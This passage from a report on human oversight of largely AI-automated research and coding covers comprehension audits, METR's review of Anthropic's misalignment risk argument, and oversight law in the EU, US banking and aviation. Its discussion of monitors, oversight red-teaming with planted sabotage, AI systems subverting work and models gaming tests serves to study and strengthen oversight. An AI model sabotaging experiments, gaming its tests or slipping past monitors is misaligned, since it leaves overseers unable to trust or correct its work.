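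"Leads" here means that Claude does most of a task from start to finish after a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues note that a person can fill this role without understanding the work. The 26% is an estimate based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screened every action before an agent could take it. Of more than a billion actions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions the software let through.

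OpenAI measures delegation by whether agents finish the tasks researchers give them. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

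The 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so it doesn't mean agents do nearly half of OpenAI's research. In its September report, OpenAI also used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded, and that system could have missed subtle faults. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report needed at least one human intervention. People still decided what to research, which results to pursue and whether to release a model.

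An intervention doesn't prove that anyone understood the work. A researcher who reads the code and spots a wrong assumption has intervened, but so has one who sees an error message and types "try again".

### What staff say about reading the code

Some of the people building AI systems have stopped reading most of the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote a 2026 personal statement on AI risk by Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." He also thought researchers were losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of work done by models.

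Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that staff had little choice but to ask a second copy of the Astra model to read what the first had produced. Roon thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes an employee who described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

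Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described a series of steps in adopting AI and placed Anthropic on step 3, moving toward step 4. At step 3, automatic reviews and limits on agents' inputs provide the protection, and people step in only for exceptions. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents.

These are remarks by a few people at two companies, and someone writing a statement about AI risk has a reason to choose striking examples. A researcher who doesn't read the code may also understand the experiment well. But OpenAI reports a change in behavior that fits the remarks. Several teams held office hours to help colleagues with failed experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Agents are probably solving these problems faster, which is useful, but the teams also hear less about what goes wrong in each other's work.

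### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic thought the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It expected little harm from the misalignment it knew about, and thought it very unlikely that a model had severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. It also argued that monitoring, restricted environments and reviews of pull requests would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

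Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for the evaluation organization METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well.

They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

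The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers did not test the safeguards themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions.

If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much damage, it becomes less safe as its abilities grow, unless the safeguards improve too. Those abilities are growing quickly. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI.

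In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought these models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Outsiders can check only part of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR also interviewed employees, but to study how fast the models were improving, not whether employees could explain what they had approved.

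### Choosing work for a comprehension audit

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, in which independent examiners would question the people responsible for a piece of AI-made work to test whether they understand it. A bad result would stop the work from going further. No laboratory has tried the scheme.

An audit covers a contribution, a unit of research work that changes the company's products or beliefs. A contribution might be a new dataset, a change to the training method, or an experiment and its conclusions, and it may include hundreds of pull requests or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, no matter how much of it agents did.

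Outside auditors would work inside the company for months, with access to its code, plans and experiment records. They would choose some contributions to review because they are important or new, and others because of warning signs, such as a team producing much more code with fewer review comments. They would choose others at random, so that results from different periods are comparable. They could also use records of conversations between researchers and agents to see how often people questioned or closely examined the agents' work.

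The auditors prepare without telling the team. They may skip an examination they consider unnecessary if they write a short report explaining why, but they must examine every contribution chosen at random. For an examination, they call a meeting at short notice so that people don't have time to learn what they should already know. If the team doesn't attend within the time limit, the work stops until it does.

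### An oral examination without AI

The meeting resembles a doctoral thesis defense and might last up to 90 minutes. Auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way, how it can fail and what changed during the work. The team may use software, including AI, to find and display its work, but not to analyze it or suggest answers. Team members must also say if an answer relies on something they learned after they finished the work.

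The required depth depends on the subject.

| Subject | Understanding required |
|---|---|
| Design, behavior of the code, and the process the team followed | Thorough |
| Main findings and analysis of results | Good familiarity and signs of proper care |
| A model's internal workings and the root causes of its behavior | No more than the industry generally has |

No single person has to know everything, but for each important aspect, at least one team member must be able to answer questions about it. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that if an expert leaves, the people who build on that expert's work should get about two months to learn an important system.

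The auditors then give one of three grades.

| Grade | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Somebody could answer adequately on every aspect examined | Optional advice |
| Conditional pass | A gap in a less important part | A deadline to close the gap, then a follow-up check |
| Failure | A critical gap, or many gaps in an important part | Development stops, along with every release that depends on the work |

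A failure also blocks internal releases, which matters because laboratories use models long before the public does. The restrictions last until auditors confirm that the team has corrected the failure. The team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. After repeated failures, or a single failure that affects a critical system, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases.

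### A failure and a debatable pass

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grades with two invented cases drafted with Claude. In one, agents wrote about 70% of a program that trains many versions of a model, scores them and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The team leader's colleagues had reviewed every pull request. The leader explained the design well and said that the program left out any training run that ended early.

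When an auditor asked to see where this happened, a colleague found that it didn't. The program replaced an unfinished run's missing scores with the median scores of the finished runs, so a run that stopped early could win based on scores for tests it had not completed. Nobody knew whether any run had won this way. The team failed because it had misunderstood how the program selected the model that other people would use.

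In the other case, an engineer ran a set of tests twice after one result swung by six points, and reported only the second run. The engineer listed the possible causes and explained why they hadn't investigated further, but couldn't justify leaving out the first run and hadn't recorded the problem in the bug tracker. This team passed with advice to be more rigorous, because the audit assesses whether people understand their work, not whether they made good decisions.

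The second verdict seems debatable. The engineer had claimed that the unexplained problem couldn't have affected the reported results, but the claim did not hold up under questioning. Another auditor might well have called this a lack of understanding. The verdict also means that a contribution can pass on poor evidence, so a laboratory would still need people to check the research itself.

### Seventeen audits

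If a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, by the usual sampling formula. Bodkin and colleagues suggest 17 as a modest number of audits for three months.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Chance that 17 audits find at least one |
|---|---|
| 25% | 99% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 5% | 58% |

If auditors recognize only half of the failures, the 99% chance of detection falls to about 90%. Even if all 17 teams pass, the true failure rate could be as high as 16%. The scheme is good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding, but it could easily miss one dangerous project that nobody understands.

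The audits would cover only a small sample of the work, so they would directly catch very little of the bad work. Most of the benefit has to come from what the laboratory does afterward, such as examining more of its work, and from people taking more care because they might be audited.

### Minimum understanding and metrics for automated research

In a related proposal earlier in 2026, Lin and colleagues argued that oversight becomes empty below a minimum level of human understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. People would regularly have to show, without using AI, that they were above the threshold, and institutions would act if they weren't. Bodkin and colleagues object that the proposal doesn't explain how an AI laboratory should apply it or what a bad result would stop. They supply a procedure, but auditors must still judge what counts as a pass, so they haven't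 really found the threshold either.

In 2026, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed ways to measure how far AI has automated AI research and how this affects oversight. Their metrics include how researchers spend their time, how well AI performs on research tasks and how often AI systems subvert the work. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on some of the same things.

Two of the proposals test oversight more directly. In oversight red-teaming, a laboratory tells an AI system to sabotage an experiment, then checks whether the laboratory's normal safeguards catch the attempt. In an oversight effectiveness retrospective, the laboratory examines known defects to determine how much human and automated review each had received and how long each went undetected.

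| Proposal | What it measures | What a bad result stops |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Whether people's unaided understanding is above a minimum | Left to the institution |
| Chan and colleagues | How much AI does, and how well oversight catches problems | No fixed limit |
| Comprehension audits | Whether the responsible people can explain a contribution | That contribution and releases that depend on it |

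The main advantage of an audit is that it leads to a decision. If AI leads 26% of the research this year and 50% next year, nobody can tell from those numbers when to stop. But a laboratory would do better to use both audits and red-teaming, because each can reveal problems that the other misses. A team might explain its monitoring system perfectly in an audit without knowing that the system misses four out of five sabotage attempts. Or the monitor might catch every attempt planted by a red team, even though nobody knows why it works or when it might stop working.

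### Cost, rehearsed answers and independence

The most obvious objection is the cost, which would be small for a company that runs 30,000 agents at once. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot in which two full-time auditors carry out 22 audits over about three months. This would take about 1,000 auditor hours, or roughly 45 per audit, and 150 staff hours. These figures exclude introducing the auditors to the company and giving them access.

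Failures would cost more, since a single one could delay a release worth a great deal of money. Suitable auditors are also hard to find, because they need to know as much as the experts they question, and the laboratories are trying to hire the same people.

Another objection is that teams would rehearse. Short notice, follow-up questions and the ban on AI assistance should make this harder. Bodkin and colleagues also want audits to have no effect on anyone's job or performance review, so that people have less reason to hide what they don't know. This helps individuals, but a team whose release is at stake would still have a strong reason to prepare. Rehearsal has some benefit, since someone who studies the code before the meeting may come to understand it. But it would hide the fact that nobody understood the work when they approved it.

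Auditors may also hesitate to fail a company that pays them or decides whether they can come back. The proposed remedies are to stop laboratories from choosing their own auditors and to have a separate board oversee the auditors. Refusing payment doesn't make an auditor fully independent. Chan and Huamani report that METR is funded by donations and takes no fees for its evaluations, but it depends on AI companies for access to their models and data. Its published criticism of Anthropic suggests that an organization in this position can still be frank, though having the power to halt releases would test its independence much more than publishing criticism does.

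Competition also gives laboratories a reason to make the examinations easier, because one that stops work after a failed audit may fall behind one that has no audits. Bodkin and colleagues reply that laboratories also benefit from understanding their own systems, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Neither company has agreed to let the evaluators test what its staff understand. Bodkin and colleagues accept that the strongest protection would be a rule that applies to every competitor.

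Stopping one project may set a laboratory back less than this objection assumes. In August 2026, OpenAI placed extra security restrictions on work with its Astra model. In the following week, the affected research used 59% less computing power for Astra-class models, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of the drop. A laboratory that failed an audit would probably also move its staff and chips to other projects. That makes a failure easier to accept, but the laboratory might keep producing poorly understood work where the auditors haven't looked.

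### Improving automated checks instead

Some researchers think people can't remain part of AI development for long. Bodkin and colleagues cite a plan by Lu and colleagues to automate AI research completely, without human inspection, and a startup called Recursive that uses automated reviews to catch models that game their tests. Both groups accept that nobody has solved the safety problem.

The first argument for this view is the volume of work. In August, OpenAI's agents already worked 3.1 days for every day of human work, and people need time to understand work, however quickly an agent produces it. As that ratio grows, requiring someone to understand everything will either slow research or become meaningless, because people will accept vaguer and vaguer explanations. But an hour spent improving an automatic monitor improves the checking of every later action.

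People's judgment may also become less useful. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If models eventually choose better than people, reviewers may be unable to improve a decision even when they can explain it.

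Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown automated checking to be good enough to replace human understanding, and that people should stay responsible until somebody does. Models tend to make the same mistakes, which is a bigger problem in a laboratory, where agents may also have helped build the AI reviewer. Testing the reviewer with planted sabotage would measure some of this problem, but only for the kinds of sabotage that people think to plant.

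Leading figures at both companies publicly favor keeping people involved. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories agree on limits to their models' abilities and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. Neither position requires a person to understand each contribution, so both allow extensive automated checking.

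The two approaches conflict less than they seem to. With 17 audits every three months, people can't check what 30,000 agents do, so most of the checking has to be automatic. But people write or approve the monitors, scoring programs and tests that do it, and there are far fewer of these than pieces of work that depend on them. If a laboratory can do only a few audits, it should probably audit these first, because a flaw in one could let many other flaws through.

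## What do laws and professional standards require of human oversight?

Most laws on human oversight concern AI systems in use. For example, a bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan often has to follow rules about how people supervise those decisions. If a coding agent writes an ordinary program that applies the bank's lending criteria, most of those rules don't apply, even though a bug in the program could deny loans to the same customers. Detailed rules about how companies develop software exist mainly in fields where a fault can kill people, such as aviation.

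The Bank of Thailand requires human participation or oversight when banks use AI for strategic functions such as approving loans and transfers. Kang argues that the same concern applies to how banks develop the software for these functions when agents write the code. Regulators in several countries ask for oversight in proportion to risk, but Kang finds that they don't explain how to apply this to software development. Neither the EU's AI Act nor US bank guidance specifies what share of code a person must read or how long a review must take.

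### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is probably the best-known legal rule on human oversight. It requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). High-risk systems include those that rank job applicants or assess borrowers, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts.

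| What overseers must be able to do | Example for a system that ranks job applicants |
|---|---|
| Understand its abilities and limits, and notice malfunctions | Spotting that it has begun to reject everyone from one town |
| Stay aware that people tend to rely on it too much | Remembering that a high score may discourage them from reading the application |
| Interpret its output correctly | Knowing whether a score of 80 means "suitable" or only "better than most" |
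| Ignore or reverse its output | Interviewing someone it ranked last |
| Stop it safely | Halting the rankings without losing any applications |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act lists what overseers must be able to do, but it doesn't set an amount of review. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which leaves a lot to judgment. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the article also doesn't specify how well overseers must understand the system.

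The article sets a fixed number of reviewers only for systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum, which are probably the main uses.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for systems the Act lists by their use, such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

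Writing code does not by itself make a coding agent high-risk. If an agent helps build a hiring system, Article 14 applies to how people oversee the finished system. Article 17 requires the provider to have written procedures for verifying the design and to state how often it will test the system, but lets the provider choose the frequency. The online shop's address feature isn't an AI system, so neither article covers it.

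*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how to check whether a company meets Article 14. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have attended a training course. Planting errors in the system's output and counting how many the overseers notice would be more informative, but Article 14 doesn't require it.

The AI Act's requirement to be aware of automation bias looks particularly weak. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also criticize how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between the provider and the organization that uses the system. The provider has to make awareness possible, but the organization decides how many cases an overseer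 reviews each day.

Older official guidance is more specific about what counts as oversight. EU data protection law restricts decisions about people that a machine makes alone. Under guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018, a company can't avoid these restrictions by adding token human involvement. The person has to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023, the EU's highest court went further and held that a credit score can count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. By that reasoning, a person who formally approves each loan but nearly always follows the score may not count as meaningful oversight.

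### US bank guidance leaves coding agents out

US bank regulators have long expected banks to check the mathematical models they use to set prices or predict losses. In April 2026, the regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on these checks. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote because they are "novel and rapidly evolving." It also excludes software that only follows fixed rules.

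So the guidance doesn't cover a coding agent or the interest calculator it writes, but it does cover a statistical credit model, even one written by an agent. The bank would be expected to examine that model's assumptions and design, and to compare its predictions with what borrowers actually did.

The guidance is voluntary, so regulators won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It gives a useful description of good review, which it calls "effective challenge." Reviewers need relevant expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get changes made. A skilled colleague who is always overruled to meet a release date would lack that influence.

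The guidance also covers models whose seller won't share the code. Banks can check these by learning how the model works and monitoring its results. This is a precedent for validating a model by its outcomes, although someone at the seller has usually read the code.

In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for the systems that the April guidance had left out. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each step, from a human on the loop, who supervises and needs the "authority and practical ability to intervene." Practical ability is hard to achieve, because someone with full authority to stop a bad payment may have no realistic chance of noticing it while watching thousands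 an hour.

Under the OCC's (2026) framework, banks may decide how much human involvement a system needs by considering its autonomy, how many actions it takes, how much harm a mistake could do and whether the bank could reverse it. The OCC warns against judging risk by how advanced the technology is, because a simple agent that can make payments may be more dangerous than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. This framework isn't enforceable either, and it is mainly about agents that do the bank's business rather than agents that write its software. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and says a human reviewed, edited and approved the text, but doesn't say how closely the human reviewed it.

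### Aviation's rule for unchecked tools

Aviation has much firmer rules about development. In 2011, the American standards body RTCA published DO-178C, which regulators accept as a way to show that flight software is fit for certification. The standard sorts software by the worst effect a failure could have, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (none). For levels A to C, the developer has to check all of the source code against its detailed requirements, and at levels A and B someone other than the code's author must do the check.

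A company can use a tool to skip or reduce a required check, but if nobody verifies the tool's output, the company has to qualify the tool by producing evidence that it can be trusted for that job. A companion standard, DO-330, describes five qualification levels, with level 1 the strictest.

| What the tool does | Level A software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the flight software, so it could add an error | 1 | 4 |
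| Performs a check and also justifies skipping other work | 4 | 5 |
| Performs a check, so it could miss an error | 5 | 5 |

Level 1 is about as demanding as the rules for level A flight software. The toolmaker has to write requirements for the tool, trace each one through the design to the code, and test the result thoroughly. Companies have done this for programs that turn precise diagrams into code.

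A coding agent could not realistically meet that standard today, because nobody can trace a requirement to particular parameters of the model, and the same request may produce different code on different days. Even level 5, which mainly requires showing that the tool does what its users need, would be hard for an AI reviewer to meet. The best reviewer that Yang and colleagues tested found about 72% of known bugs, which is a poor basis for dropping a check meant to cover all the code.

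An aircraft company can use an agent without qualifying it if the company fully verifies what the agent writes, but the agent then saves time only on the writing. Most aviation companies treat compilers the same way, testing the compiled program instead of qualifying the compiler.

A more promising approach is to have the agent supply a formal proof with its code and to qualify the small program that checks the proof. Another companion standard, DO-333, already lets formal analysis replace some testing. Someone would still have to review the requirements.

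General standards for AI companies are much less strict. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI are both certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Auditors check that a company has management processes, but they don't check whether its staff understand the systems they build.

### Who pays for a defect in code nobody read?

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect whether or not anyone was careless. This makes claims simpler for injured consumers, who don't have to prove that somebody should have read the code. A company also can't avoid liability by proving that its engineers read every line.

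Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the new rules apply to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. Countries had until December 9 to write them into national law, and many were late. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports that the German parliament passed its law in October. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament on December 4. Until a country passes its law, an injured customer there generally can't use the directive against a company.

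Under the directive, a court can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. It can also order the company to disclose evidence in a form that people can understand. Both rules could cause problems for a software factory. A company whose staff have never read the code may find it hard to explain, and a judge may not accept several million lines of code and a satisfaction score as adequate evidence.

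Many countries let manufacturers defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defense shouldn't help a company that didn't look for defects, because a bug that a competent reader could have found was discoverable.

The directive's main limit is the kind of harm it covers. People can claim for injury and damaged property, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) notes that they can also claim for lost data. They can't claim for a purely financial loss or a breach of privacy alone. If the shop's agents exposed every customer's account, the customers would have to rely on data protection law instead.

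Business customers mostly depend on their contracts, because the directive would not let a company recover money it lost through a fault in software like StrongDM's. Stanford Law School notes that sellers of AI-built products still use the "as is" disclaimers they used when engineers read the code. A seller could instead offer a warranty tied to how well its software performs in testing, but nobody has done so. Insurers have no category for unreviewed software, and no industry standard defines an adequate test score. Utah, by contrast, barred the AI company in its prescribing pilot from disclaiming liability.

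Many legal claims in the US depend on carelessness, and for those it could matter that nobody read the code. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the burden of a precaution with the chance of harm multiplied by its size. This is close to the calculation for how long to check a draft. In the earlier example with a 5% defect rate, nine minutes of checking prevented about 25 minutes of expected loss, so skipping the check would be careless by Hand's rule, though courts rarely have figures this exact.

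A company could reply that its competitors don't read their code either. Hand rejected a similar argument in 1932, when he held the owners of two tugboats responsible for lacking working radios, although few tugs carried them. He reasoned that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. His reasoning could eventually favor software factories, because if AI reviewers became clearly better than people, a company that relied only on human readers might be negligent.

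### Green and Elish on oversight that can't work

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks oversight requirements can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to do things that research suggests they can't do well, such as recognizing when an algorithm is wrong. The requirement makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can buy software it would otherwise have to reject, because an official will supposedly catch its mistakes.

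Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works before using one. The public would then have a say in whether to go ahead.

Much of Green's evidence comes from officials who use predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Those officials may never learn whether a prediction was right, while a code reviewer can run the program. Green's criticism still applies fairly well to code review, since participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment could run the code but missed most of the silent defects. A company that promises human review of all its agents' code should be able to say what share of defects its own reviewers catch.

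In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the person nearest to an automated system, such as a reviewer, can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation and the company behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, and much of the early blame fell on them. The healthcare practice's backup monitors had the same flaw as the light.

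The human overseer can also deserve part of the blame. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators faulted both the driver and Uber, which had reduced the crew from two people to one and did little to keep the remaining driver alert.

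A developer who has to approve twenty large changes before lunch is in a similar position. If one of them exposes customers' accounts, the records will show that the developer approved it, but probably not that a manager set the quota.

### Does accountability make people check?

A common reply to Green and Elish is that people take more care when they have to answer for the result. The evidence partly supports this. In the 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues, 25 commercial pilots used a simulator where the automation sometimes failed. Telling some of the pilots that they would have to justify their performance made no clear difference. But the pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them.

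A later experiment is better evidence because the researchers decided who was accountable for what. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. Accountability for something else, such as quick responses, did not help in the same way. A team that names an owner for each change but praises people for fast approvals may therefore get little benefit from naming one.

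In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully only under certain conditions. People have to know they will be held accountable before they make up their minds, and they shouldn't know which answer their audience wants. The audience should be well informed and care about how people reached the decision as well as how it turned out.

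Blaming a change's approver after it causes an outage meets few of these conditions. A comprehension audit or a random check of past reviews comes closer, since examiners can ask what the reviewer looked at even if nothing went wrong. Still, these experiments were short and used tasks unlike code review, and accountability can't give reviewers more time.

Some industries require a qualified person to take responsibility. Nuclear plant operators need a license, and in the EU a qualified person has to certify each batch of medicine before a company can sell it. These people can lose their professional standing if they approve bad work, which gives them a strong reason to reject it. Software has little tradition of this. US licensing boards introduced a software engineering exam in 2013, but only 81 people took it, and the boards dropped it in 2019.
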